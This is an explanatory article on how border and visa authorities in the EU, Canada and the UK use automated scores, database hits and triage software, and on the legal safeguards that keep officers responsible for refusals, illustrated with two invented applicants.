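# Keeping officers in charge of border decisions that use AI: referral queues, scores with reasons, and the ban on automated refusal

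## How an application passes from a model to an officer

Many border and visa authorities now use software to sort applications to travel to a country, enter it or stay there. Some programs compare an application with police and immigration databases, some apply fixed rules, and some calculate a score from patterns in past cases. Governments that use these tools often give assurances about who makes the final decision. In an answer reproduced on openparliament.ca, the Canadian government told Parliament that only an immigration officer can refuse an application. How much this protects an applicant depends on what happens to the file before the officer opens it.

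The software affects four kinds of decision. A visa is permission that a consulate or ministry grants before the journey, after checking documents on the applicant's purpose, money and plans to return. Travellers whose nationality exempts them from visas increasingly need a travel authorisation, which they request through a short online form that the authority checks mostly against databases. In the United Kingdom, software does most of the first checks on identity, criminality and basic eligibility, and a caseworker reviews refused applications, according to the International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*. The EU's equivalent, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), was not yet operating on 23 November 2026, according to El Cronista's *España pedirá el permiso ETIAS a viajeros de 59 países y territorios* (2026).

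At the border, guards choose which travellers to send from the passport desk to a *second-line check*, a longer inspection. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a European Commission guide to how the EU's AI law applies in this field, gives the example of a risk score that combines a traveller's history, travel patterns and watchlist matches. Software can also guide enforcement against people already in the country, by helping staff choose which cases to open and whom to visit, detain or remove. A person on a list of these cases may not have applied for anything and may not know that the list exists.

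### One invented application

Leyla, an invented applicant, is a 29-year-old pharmacist who wants to spend two weeks with her sister in the Schengen area, the group of European states that issue a common short-stay visa. Her application goes through the stages of the EU's Visa Code and the automated checks that EU legislators added in 2021, which this example assumes are running. Her consulate also has a scoring model, which is invented too.

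Leyla gives her form, fingerprints and fee to a private company that collects them for the consulate. The Visa Code (European Union, 2009) reserves the examination, any interview and the decision for the consulate. Only authorised consular staff may enter her data in the Visa Information System, the EU's shared database of visa applications. Staff first check that the application arrived in time and that nothing is missing. If something is missing, they normally return the papers and the fee without examining the case.

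The system then compares Leyla's data with records of lost passports, entry bans, past overstays and criminal convictions, and with Europol and Interpol files. Under the European Union's 2021 amendments, a *hit* occurs when her data match a record fully or in part, and a manual sets how probable a partial match must be. Leyla's application produces a hit because a woman with almost the same name and the same date of birth once overstayed. An officer, who has to verify the hit by hand, sees from the passport details that the record belongs to someone else and erases the false hit.

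If the match is a more sensitive one, concerning an arrest warrant, a conviction, Europol data or a watchlist, the visa file shows only that further verification is needed. A separate authority checks the identity within two working days and, if the match is confirmed, sends the visa authority a reasoned opinion, in most cases within seven days of the alert. If no opinion arrives in time, the law treats this as no objection to the visa. Matches with alerts on missing people, or on people whom the police want checked discreetly, do not appear in the visa file.

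Next the system compares some of Leyla's details with *risk indicators*, descriptions of groups that officials associate with overstaying or another risk. Her age band, city and occupation fit one of them. The consulate's own model then scores her predicted risk of overstaying at 64 out of 100. The consulate has set its threshold at 60, so her file goes to a small queue whose officers look harder at money and employment. Files that score below 60 go to the general queue.

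The officer who opens the file must judge whether Leyla has a credible purpose, enough money and valid insurance, whether she poses a security risk, and whether she intends to leave before the visa expires. The officer may interview her or ask for more documents, and does both. Leyla's employer confirms her salary but doesn't say whether her job will be open when she returns. The officer refuses the visa because of reasonable doubts about her intention to leave. The normal deadline is 15 days, and the consulate may extend it to 45 when a case needs more scrutiny.

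Leyla receives a standard form with the reasons for the refusal. They concern her intention to leave, and from them alone she cannot tell that her file went to this officer because of a score. She may appeal under the national law of the state that refused her. The consulate must keep the file for at least a year, or until an appeal ends if that is later, and the file must contain enough to reconstruct the background to the decision.

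### Output, referral and decision

Three separate acts took place between the database and the refusal, and public statements about "the system" often run them together.

| Act | Who or what performs it | What it may settle | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a *model output* (a score, category or flag) or a hit | Software, with rules or a model that officials approved | No refusal; in some systems, an approval or part of one | An entry in the file, unless the law keeps it out |
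| *Referral* | Software or a clerk, applying a threshold or rule | Which officer examines the file, how soon and how closely | A place in a *referral queue*, sometimes with case notes |
| *Officer decision* | A named official | Approval or refusal | The decision, the grounds of a refusal and the file behind them |

An automated system can lawfully approve some applications, in part or in full. *Uses of technology across the department*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), lists one tool that approves the eligibility part of routine visitor visa applications and another that can approve an electronic travel authorisation outright. ETIAS would also issue an authorisation automatically when the checks find no hit, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). Refusals face stricter limits. When a Schengen visa application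 matches a risk indicator, the European Union forbids the visa authority to decide automatically on that basis and requires it to assess the person individually.

A referral does not formally decide an application, but official sources disagree about whether it influences the decision. IRCC says in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* that its triage matches files to officers with the right expertise "without influencing their decisions". The AI Act Service Desk holds that when tools score, flag or rank a named person for further checks, their outputs "materially influence the substance of the assessment", and it classes those tools as high-risk. It exempts software that only assigns files for administrative handling, uses public, objective criteria, and does not affect how closely anyone examines the files. The classification therefore depends largely on what a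 queue is for. Leyla's queue exists because of a prediction about her conduct, so it would be classed as high-risk.

Officers sometimes have little discretion even over the decision itself. If Leyla had been subject to an entry ban in the Schengen Information System, the police and border database that the member states share, the Visa Code would have required a refusal, apart from exceptional visas for a limited territory. The officer's main task would then have been to check that the ban concerned her. "An officer decides" covers both this identity check and the judgment about whether an applicant will go home.

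### Hits, risk rules and learned scores

A database hit is a claim that the applicant or her passport is the one in the record. It can mislead because the match may be wrong or because the record itself may be. Comparing documents, photographs or fingerprints can expose only a wrong match. The legal scholars Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish automated data matching of this kind from automated risk assessment through profiling in both ETIAS and the revised visa system.

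A risk rule starts from a group. Officials look for groups of travellers with abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal, work out which characteristics the members share, and write those characteristics into an indicator. The European Union's *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist* permits indicators that combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and job group. Sex or age may not be the sole basis, and race, ethnic origin, religion and political opinion are off limits altogether. (Nationality is on the permitted list and ethnic origin on the forbidden one, although the two often go together.)

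When such a rule flags Leyla, it shows only that she fits the description. No document can prove the flag false, because it contains no statement about anything she did. The indicators may also draw on abnormal rates of earlier visa refusals, alongside actual overstays, so a group that officers have often refused on risk grounds can attract closer checks because of those refusals.

A learned score comes from software that finds patterns in past cases. IRCC gives the example of a tool that scans a large number of previously reviewed applications and estimates how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. Leyla's invented score predicts what travellers will do rather than what officers will decide, so a model would need entry and exit records to learn it. If past officers were too harsh or too lenient, a model that learns from their decisions will tend to repeat the same errors.

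Rules learned by a machine can still be readable. Diaz, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the Integration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) into Border Management Systems*, describe a black-box system as one whose user can see the input and output but not the process in between. IRCC says it uses no such technology to make decisions on applications. Its machine-generated rules have an if-then form, and lawyers, policy staff, migration officers and data analysts review them before use. IRCC does not publish the rules, so outsiders have to rely on its account of what they contain.

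The label "AI" is also a poor guide to what a tool does to an applicant. In *Visas*, a written parliamentary answer, the UK minister Malhotra (2024) denied that either the country's former visa streaming tool or its successor used AI, yet the streaming tool sorted people by risk. Similarly, according to the AI Act Service Desk, if an AI module produces only group statistics and an ordinary rules engine applies them to named travellers, neither part is high-risk alone, but the combination is.

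### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A score has no effect until officials choose a *threshold*, the value at which a file changes track. With the same documents, Leyla's score of 64 would have left her in the general queue if the threshold had been 70. The model cannot choose the threshold, which depends on how many files staff can examine closely and how much risk officials will accept.

A *false positive* is someone the system flags who would have gone home on time, and a *false negative* is someone it passes who then overstays. Lowering the threshold catches more overstayers but also flags more people who would have left. Where overstaying is rare, even a fairly accurate model may flag mostly harmless applicants. Database matching involves the same trade-off, because a loose definition of a partial match finds misspelt names and aliases but also flags people like Leyla, whose details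 resemble somebody else's.

Some errors are easier to discover than others. An overstay eventually appears in the border records, but if a flagged applicant never gets a visa, she cannot show that she would have left on time, and nobody learns whether the flag was a mistake. The consequences of an error also depend on what happens to files on either side of the threshold. In a tool that only approves, wrongly classing a simple file as complex means a wait for an officer, while the opposite mistake grants eligibility to someone an officer would have turned down. In a tool that looks for risk, a wrongly flagged file goes to an officer who may have reason to expect trouble.

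### What the officer sees

That expectation depends partly on what arrives with the file. A *bare score* gives the officer a number, colour or rank without the facts or rules that produced it. The UK's old streaming tool produced labels of this kind. It sorted visa applications into green, amber and red for low, medium and high risk, according to the magazine The Justice Gap. A *reasons-bearing score* comes with the facts, rule and source behind it, in a form the officer can check. In Leyla's case, it would include the indicator, the three details that matched, and the overstay statistics officials used to create the indicator.

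*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Leyla's officer would have shown it if the score of 64 was the reason for not asking the employer one more question. *Blinding* is meant to prevent this by withholding the output from the officer who decides. This is hard to do, because an officer who receives only files scoring above 60 can guess that the score was high.

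In *approval-only automation*, a system may approve an application, or one part of it, but never refuse it. An *override* is an officer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. IRCC counts officers' power to overturn an automated eligibility finding among its safeguards. Because the Canadian tools never recommend refusal, officers can use that power only to reverse a favourable finding.

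### The main positions

Some would require an officer to make every refusal and would ban *automated refusal*, which takes effect without an officer assessing the individual case. Their reason is that a person with the whole file can catch a false match or a crude rule. Others would let software approve the easy cases and hide its output from the officers who decide the rest, so that a poor score cannot influence their judgment. A third group would not rely on officers as the safeguard. They can cite a study, covered in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, in which automated triage affects results well before anyone signs a refusal.

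## The case for leaving every refusal to an officer

If a model is reliable enough to approve an application on its own, it isn't obvious why an officer should have to make the refusals. The usual answer combines two separate claims, that a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval and that an officer can protect the applicant in ways software can't. The first could be true even if officers were no better than software at avoiding wrongful refusals.

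### How the two errors differ

Someone who is wrongly refused loses the trip, which may have been for a holiday or a parent's funeral. The refusal also counts against the next application. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), which created ETIAS, requires the system to search for earlier refusals of a visa or travel authorisation, and a match prevents automatic approval.

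A wrongly approved traveller still faces other checks. An ETIAS authorisation will not guarantee entry, because border police will still inspect the passport and check the other entry conditions, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, a Serbian news report. If a member state later bans the traveller, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021) requires national staff to revoke the authorisation. But no one reconsiders a refusal unless the traveller appeals or applies again.

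Approval and refusal also require different findings about the traveller. In the preamble to the 2018 regulation, the European Parliament and Council describe a travel authorisation as a decision that there are no factual indications or reasonable grounds for thinking the person poses a risk. A database search that finds nothing comes close to establishing that. A refusal requires such grounds, and somebody has to judge whether an old overstay or a resemblance to a risk profile is serious enough. This argument is weaker for visas. Leyla had to show a credible purpose and enough money, so automatic approval of her visa would also have replaced an officer's judgment.

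How likely an applicant must be to break the rules before refusal is justified depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that the applicant would break the rules, *A* the harm of approving someone who does, and *R* the harm of refusing someone who would not have. Approval then has an expected harm of *pA*, and refusal an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusal does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *R*/(*A* + *R*). That threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and 80% if a wrongful refusal is four times as harmful as a wrongful approval.

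Software can apply an 80% threshold as easily as a 50% one, though. The greater harm of a wrongful refusal is a reason to require stronger evidence before refusing anyone, whether an officer or software makes the decision. Justifying the requirement for an officer also means showing that officers find evidence the software lacks, or that the state owes applicants a person's judgment regardless of its accuracy.

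### What an officer can add

An officer can ask the applicant questions. In *Boudjlida* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that national authorities must hear a foreign national before ordering him to leave, so that he can correct mistakes and raise personal circumstances that bear on the decision. Software that works from a form has only the fields its designers thought to include. In Leyla's case, one more question to her employer might have removed the doubt.

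Some evidence suggests that human review removes many errors. EU countries compare airline booking data with police databases and risk criteria to look for people involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that staff who reviewed the automated matches one by one rejected at least five in six. The figures measure how often reviewers disagreed with the software, not how often they were right. Checking whether a passenger matches a police record is also usually easier than predicting whether a tourist will go home.

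Individual assessment matters most when the software relies on a group profile. Suppose that 8 in 100 travellers who fit a risk indicator overstay, compared with 1 in 100 travellers overall. Refusing everyone who fits the indicator would turn away 92 people who would have left on time for every 8 who would have overstayed. An officer can't be sure who the 8 are, but she can consider earlier trips or family responsibilities, which the indicator leaves out. One can also object on principle that the rule would refuse people for their age and home town when they had done nothing wrong.

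A named officer can also answer for the decision. A supervisor or a court can ask her what evidence she relied on and why she thought it was enough. When a refusal is automated, the people who supplied the data, wrote the rule and set the threshold share responsibility, and none of them has looked at the applicant's case.

But accountability may make officers more likely to refuse. If an officer approves a traveller who then commits a serious crime, she may have to explain the approval in public, but if she refuses a harmless tourist, she will rarely hear of the case again. Unless superiors and courts examine refusals as closely as approvals that went wrong, she has a reason to refuse whenever she is in doubt.

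### The costs of approving and of waiting

Wrongful approvals can have victims too. If approving the wrong person is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the formula sets the threshold for refusal at a probability of only 10%. That ratio would be hard to defend for a tourist who might overstay by a month, but it is easier to defend for someone with links to a violent group. The European Parliament and Council also weigh these dangers differently. For family members of EU citizens who are applying with free-movement rights, they forbid refusals based on the risk of illegal immigration but allow refusals based on a security risk or a high epidemic risk.

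Wrongful approvals may also harm other applicants. Each overstay raises the recorded overstay rate for people of the same age, nationality and occupation, and officials use these rates to write risk indicators.

These drawbacks are a stronger argument against automatic approval than for automatic refusal. A government that worried enough about them could have an officer decide every application, but everyone would then have to wait, including the large majority whose applications raise no concern.

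Delay is a harder objection for defenders of officer refusals to answer, because it falls on the people the officer is supposed to protect. Most ETIAS applicants should get an answer within minutes, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, but those with hits have to wait for staff. The ordinary time limit is 96 hours. If the authority requests documents, the applicant has 10 days to reply and the authority has another 96 hours to decide, which adds up to about 18 days if everyone uses the full time. With an interview, the European Parliament and Council's limits add up to about 29 days. Someone travelling to a funeral on Friday would miss it if approval came the following week, just as if they had been refused.

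Some applicants might do better with an instant automated refusal and a right to request a quick review by an officer. A traveller who had mistyped her passport number, for example, could correct it the same afternoon. But applicants who don't know about the review, or who give up, would be left with a refusal that no person had examined.

A deadline with a default outcome would address the delay without removing the officer. ETIAS has one for consultations between member states. If the consulted country doesn't reply within 60 hours, its silence counts as a favourable opinion. The rules on examining applications set no comparable default for the 96-hour limit on the decision itself, so an application isn't automatically approved when that limit passes.

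### How ETIAS would handle an application

The ETIAS procedure is not yet in use. Officials first planned to launch it in November 2023, then in 2024, in 2025 and in the last quarter of 2026, according to Narcity. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that EU authorities had removed the late-2026 date from the official website, and Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported the delay in August 2026. According to Kurir, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told member states before their October summit that the system would start in 2027. Narcity cites a Polish newspaper report that Warsaw expects the launch between April and June. There is no official date, and in December 2026 Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Reise-App* still described ETIAS as not yet introduced. Nobody has therefore received an ETIAS refusal,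 so the legal texts are the only basis for judging how strong its safeguards are.

The central rules on officers' decisions date from 2018. Legislators added database checks and record-keeping duties in 2021, and made further changes with effect from 12 June 2026. According to Eurlexa, a site that tracks amendments to EU law, the 2026 changes include an addition to the article that sets out which databases national staff may consult.

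Leyla needs a visa, so she would not use ETIAS. Marko, another invented traveller, is a 26-year-old electrician from Niš in Serbia, whose citizens can visit the Schengen area without a visa. He wants to spend a week in Vienna, so he fills in an online form and pays €20. On the form, he has to state whether he has been convicted of a terrorist offence in the past 25 years, or of another listed offence in the past 15.

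The system checks that the form is complete and that Marko has paid. It then compares his details with earlier ETIAS applications, with EU databases on entry bans, border crossings, visas, asylum and criminal convictions, and with Europol and Interpol data. It also checks his details against the risk indicators and the ETIAS watchlist, which covers people connected with terrorism or other serious crime. If it finds no hit, it issues the authorisation and no officer sees the file. Under the 2021 amendments on EUR-Lex, a partial match counts as a hit, as it does for visas.

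Marko has the same two kinds of hit as Leyla, one from someone with a similar name who overstayed and one from a risk indicator. The ETIAS Central Unit, a team at the EU border agency Frontex, has 12 hours to verify both.

The Central Unit sees that the overstayer is someone else and deletes the false hit. If that had been Marko's only hit, the system would have issued his authorisation automatically. But the Central Unit can't clear the risk indicator, because it only verifies whether Marko's details correspond to the indicator, and they do. Each member state has a national unit that examines ETIAS applications by hand, and one of these units has to assess whether he is likely to overstay.

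Some files go to a national unit even if the Central Unit has no match to confirm. An applicant's file goes there if they answer yes to the question about convictions, even with no other hit. Since the 2021 amendments, every file with a watchlist hit goes there too. The amendments also exclude watchlist hits from those the Central Unit may see, so it can't clear someone who merely shares a name with a suspect.

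The country that supplied the matching data normally takes the file. No country's records produced Marko's risk-indicator hit, so his file goes to Austria, his first destination. Article 26(6) bans automatic decisions here, as the rules for visas do. An Austrian officer must individually assess whether Marko poses a security, illegal-immigration or high epidemic risk. The ban covers any decision, so the unit could not automatically approve him on the basis of the hit either.

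If the form doesn't give the officer enough to decide, she may ask Marko for more information or documents, choosing from a fixed list of requests. An interview is a last resort if serious doubts remain after he has replied. If he lives more than 500 kilometres from the nearest consulate, the officer must offer him a video interview. If he attends in person, a consular official may question him on points that the national unit has chosen and then write an opinion for the officer who decides. The official who questions Marko may therefore not be the one who refuses him.

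The regulation also lets the officer refuse Marko without asking him anything. This is a serious gap, because the procedure's defenders rely on the applicant's chance to be heard. A court might close it by applying the general right to a hearing from *Boudjlida*, but the ruling would come too late for Marko's trip.

Article 26(7) requires a record of the officer's decision. The system automatically enters the time of each operation, the data behind the hit and the identity of the staff member who assessed the risk. The officer must add the result of her assessment and her justification for approving or refusing. The 2021 amendments require a similar record from the Central Unit, whose staff must justify how they resolved each hit.

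The Central Unit must also send regular reports on false hits to the Commission and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases. Those reports could reveal a matching rule that too often matches travellers to someone else's record. They cover only database matches, so they would not reveal a risk indicator that mostly flags harmless travellers.

These rules make it possible to find out who refused Marko and what she wrote, but they don't set a minimum for how much work she had to do before refusing him. An officer who glanced at the file and typed a standard sentence would still have filled in every required entry, although a court might find the assessment inadequate.

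### Refusals the officer has to make

Some hits leave the officer no choice. If the Schengen Information System lists Marko's passport as lost, stolen or invalidated, or contains an entry ban against him, Article 26(3)(a) obliges the national unit to refuse. If the hit is a past overstay or visa refusal, the unit can decide either way. The outcome can also depend on which database holds the record. The officer assesses the risk when Interpol lists a passport as stolen, but must refuse when the Schengen system does.

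One reason to make some refusals compulsory is that an entry ban, which follows an earlier decision against the person, would mean little if the next country could ignore it. But even if the officer finds that another country imposed the ban without good reason, she can't issue an ordinary authorisation. The exception, as with visas, is an authorisation valid only in a limited territory, which a member state may grant on humanitarian grounds, for example.

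Legislators made a different choice for EU citizens' relatives with free-movement rights. If such an applicant has an entry ban, the national unit must find out why and disregard the ban if the reason was a risk of illegal immigration. Officers could in principle make the same check for Marko, but it would take more time, and countries would have to accept that others may question their bans.

A foreign official can also bind the officer. Suppose Germany and Slovenia had both supplied data that led to hits on Marko, and Germany was responsible for his file. Germany would have to consult Slovenia, which could give a favourable or negative opinion, with reasons. Under Article 28(7), a negative opinion obliges the German unit to refuse, even if its officer finds the reasons unconvincing. Europol's negative opinions do not bind her in this way. The log would also show the Slovenian unit's work,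 so an investigator could trace the judgment to that unit, but Marko's appeal would be against Germany, under German law.

An officer must also refuse an applicant who misses an interview. Where the officer is free to decide, the deadline may limit what she can do. If the Central Unit uses its full 12 hours and a consulted country its full 60, the responsible unit has 24 of the 96 hours left to weigh the opinion and decide. It can extend the period by asking the applicant for information that the assessment needs, but it can't take another day just because a file is difficult. Officers with many such files would have little time for the individual assessment that is supposed to protect people like Marko.

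### Human review in other laws

Other European laws give officers a role in automated decisions, but few prohibit automated refusal outright. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most handling of personal data in the EU. The passenger name record directive of 2016 governs the airline booking data that police screen, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

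| Law | Does it ban automated refusal outright? | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| ETIAS regulation, Article 26(6) | Yes, where the ground is a risk-indicator hit | Staff handle other hits too, but some compel a refusal |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | EU or national law may authorise it with suitable safeguards |
| Passenger name record directive | Yes, if the refusal rests only on automated processing of booking data | Covers only data that authorities use against terrorism and serious crime |
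| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Requires a design that people can oversee |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No | Requires safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a visa refusal clearly does. But the article makes an exception for decisions authorised by law, so a government that wanted automated refusals could try to legislate for them. Its other exceptions, for explicit consent and for contracts, fit border decisions poorly. An authority might also add a brief human check so that its decisions are not based "solely" on automated processing. However, in *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself when lenders drew strongly on it.

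The passenger name record directive is stricter. Staff must review every automated match individually, and authorities may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on automated processing. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Member states must give reviewers clear criteria so that reviewers treat similar matches alike, and authorities should generally prefer the reviewer's result when it differs from the software's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review, partly because it may be impossible to find out why such a system flagged someone. The judgment doesn't automatically extend to visa decisions, but it gives reviewers more guidance than Article 26 of the ETIAS regulation does.

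Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires authorities that use the system to assign trained staff with the necessary authority. Neither article reserves refusals for an officer, so the bans on automated refusal in other laws remain important. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt migration and border authorities from this two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate.

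The high-risk duties for migration and border tools will not apply until 2 December 2027. Legislators postponed them from August 2026 in an amending law that The National Law Review covered in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act gives AI components of ETIAS and the EU's other large border databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027. If ETIAS starts in the spring of 2027, it could run for more than three years before any AI in it has to meet the Act's oversight requirements.

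Under the UK Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no "meaningful human involvement" went into it. An authority may take such a decision, even one with serious consequences, if it tells the person and lets her respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. British law therefore allows an automated refusal that an officer examines only afterwards. Current practice for travel authorisations is more cautious, because a caseworker reviews refused applications.

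The UK Act does not set a minimum amount of work for the officer. Any assessment of whether her involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations that classify particular arrangements as meaningful involvement or not. An officer who sees only a red label and clicks "refuse" would probably not meet the test. The answer is less clear for an officer who spends three minutes reading the file with the same label at the top of the screen.

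## The case for automating approvals and hiding the model's result from officers

One way to address the red label is to hide it from officers, who can't defer to an assessment they never see. If the software can also only approve applications, its mistakes should at most leave an applicant waiting for an ordinary examination. Canada does both in its triage of visitor visa applications, which is the fullest working example of this approach.

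### How the Canadian system sorts applications

A Canadian visa officer has to decide both *eligibility* and *admissibility*. Eligibility concerns the visit itself, including whether the applicant has enough money and will leave on time. Admissibility concerns bars to entry, such as a criminal record or a security risk. The triage software deals with eligibility.

According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, the department began a pilot in 2018 on online applications from China. By 2020 it was running three systems, one for China and two for India, as Nalbandian (2021) reports in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*. In January 2022, after using the triage on more than a million applications, IRCC extended it to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

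Two sets of rules sort the applications. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a blog post that draws on internal government records, describes how they worked in China. Officers in Beijing used statistics, industry trends and past files to write the set that ran first. Software then produced the second set by searching old applications for combinations of characteristics that reliably went with approval or refusal.

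The software's rules come from a *decision tree*, a branching series of either-or questions about the applicant. Each applicant's answers lead to a single end point, called a leaf. Suppose Leyla wants to visit a cousin in Toronto. In an invented tree, the questions might be whether she has held a Canadian visa in the past 10 years, then whether she has a job, then whether she is travelling alone. Every past applicant with the same answers sits on the same leaf. If officers approved 98% of them and IRCC requires at least 97%, that leaf becomes a rule for approving eligibility. If officers approved only 90%, Leyla's file goes to an officer.

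The system approves eligibility for applications it identifies as routine, then passes them to an officer, who checks admissibility and makes the final decision. These include applications from some people who have received a Canadian visa in the past 10 years. The system sorts the remaining files by complexity, and officers assess them in full. IRCC says the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

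Calling the tiers a measure of "complexity" can be misleading. Meurrens Law calls the China pilot's tiers low, medium and high risk, and the decision tree was trained on past approvals and refusals. A file labelled complex may therefore be hard to assess, or it may just resemble files that officers refused in the past.

IRCC announced a more cautious design for visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer. Machine-generated rules could help approve eligibility, IRCC (2022) said, but only officer-written rules would sort non-routine files. This would keep patterns of past refusals from influencing the difficult cases. However, IRCC's list of tools includes both kinds of rule for sorting visitor records, as it does for visitor visas.

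### What automatic approval gains

The most obvious gain is time. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that the system made eligibility assessment of non-complex files 87% faster. If 40% of files were routine and would otherwise take as long as the rest, officers would spend about 35% less time on eligibility. The real saving is probably smaller, because routine files are already quicker to assess and officers still have to check admissibility. The 87% is also IRCC's own figure. The department spent about 15 million Canadian dollars on analytics over five years, mainly on salaries, hardware and software.

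Applicants with harder cases could also benefit if officers use the time they save to read those files more carefully. The design doesn't guarantee this, because a department could instead use the time to handle more applications with the same staff.

Some Canadian tools go further and approve an application outright. IRCC's list shows where the department has drawn the line.

| Program | What software can approve | What an officer still decides | Source of the rules |
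|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from abroad | Eligibility, in routine cases | Admissibility and the final decision | Officers and machine learning |
| Work permit extensions | Eligibility, in routine cases | Admissibility and the final decision | Officers |
| Private refugee sponsorship | The sponsor's part, in routine cases | The refugee's part and the final decision | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | Some whole applications | Applications the software does not approve | Officers |
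| Electronic travel authorisation | Some whole applications | Applications the software does not approve | Officers |

The programs on the list use machine-generated rules only where an officer still makes the final decision, and officers wrote all the rules where software issues the final approval. This is sensible because a learned pattern can fail in ways nobody anticipated, and an officer who sees the file afterwards may notice. But officer-written rules can also be wrong, and in the two programs at the bottom of the table, no officer looks at an approved file before the traveller gets an answer.

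Neither program lets software refuse anyone. IRCC explains that under the temporary Ukrainian program, officers may still approve an application that a rule has removed from automatic processing. So applicants whom the software does not approve should be no worse off, provided that officers treat their files as they would have without it.

### Hiding the result

Blinding is meant to ensure that they do. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines IRCC's published impact assessment for the visitor visa system. In that assessment, IRCC states that officers will not know the rules behind the triage or the automatic approvals, and will receive no information about the system's analysis.

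The strongest reason to hide the model's result is that doing so doesn't depend on officers' self-control. An officer trained not to lean on a risk score may still do so without noticing. Without a score, she has to find her reasons in the application, and she can't blame the software if she refuses an applicant.

But officers do learn when the system has automatically found an applicant eligible, since they can overturn that finding. They can therefore also tell when it has not. An officer who receives Leyla's file without approved eligibility may conclude that the system processed it and did not clear it.

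This is an inference from the design, not from observed officer behavior. Meurrens Law raises a related worry that knowing an application's tier might sway officers, but it presents this as a presumption too.

How much an officer could learn depends on the refusal rates. Suppose that 40 of every 100 applications are routine, and that officers would refuse 2% of these after a full assessment, compared with 30% of the other 60. The overall refusal rate is then about 19%. An officer who notices that Leyla's file has no automatic approval can raise the estimated chance of refusal from 19% to 30% before reading it.

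This would be statistically correct but still unfair to Leyla. The system based its result on facts that are also in her file. If it did not approve her because she has never been to Canada, an officer who holds both that and the missing approval against her counts the same fact twice. The approval may also be missing for an innocent reason. IRCC gives the example of a rule that sends applications needing more documents to an officer.

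IRCC can reply that officers learn not to read much into the fact that a tool did not clear a file. The department says that officers approve the majority of the files that its visitor record tool does not clear. That would reassure an officer who knew it, although a majority could mean 55% or 95%. In programs where software issues final approvals, officers can infer the model's result even more easily, because they see only the files that the software did not approve.

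According to IRCC's briefing, the department already redirects a certain percentage of the applications that the system has selected for approval to a full human review, to check that the system is fair and works as intended. If these files look like all the others, an officer cannot be sure that a file without approved eligibility failed to pass.

Redirecting a small sample of routine files to officers would not weaken this signal much. With the same invented numbers, redirecting 10% of them would lower the refusal rate among files without automatic approval from 30% to 28%. Redirecting half would lower it to 23%, but would also give up half of the time saved. The two aims of the Canadian design conflict because officers save time by knowing which files the system has cleared, so they also know which ones it hasn't.

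If officers refuse many of the redirected applications in the sample, the system is approving too freely. The sample can't identify people the system should have cleared but didn't, because it contains only applications that the system cleared. IRCC could look for these people among the applications that officers later approved, but if the lack of an automated approval makes officers more suspicious, they will have refused some of these people and the count will be too low.

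IRCC could also use the redirected files to help test the leak. It could tell some officers that the system had cleared a file, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups' refusal rates.

### Mistakes that a blinded officer can't correct

Suppose that Leyla did visit Canada six years ago, under her maiden name, and the system fails to connect her with the old visa. It treats her as a first-time visitor and sends her file for a full assessment. If she mentioned the trip on her form, a careful officer will give her credit for it, and the error will only have delayed her application. If she didn't, the officer has no reason to look for an earlier visit. A result that included a reason, such as "no earlier Canadian visa found", would have prompted the officer to ask about one.

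An error in the applicant's favour is harder to catch. If the system attached another woman's visa to Leyla's file and approved her eligibility, the officer would go straight to admissibility. The officer may revisit eligibility if she finds information that affects it, but she doesn't know what the approval was based on, so she has no particular reason to check the old visa. Even if she found the mistake and decided the case correctly, she might not realise that the system had relied on the wrong visa, and the same false link could affect Leyla's next application.

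ETIAS staff can delete a false hit because the procedure shows them the hit. Hiding a database match from an officer therefore removes a useful safeguard, while less is lost by hiding a learned score, which she can't check against Leyla's documents.

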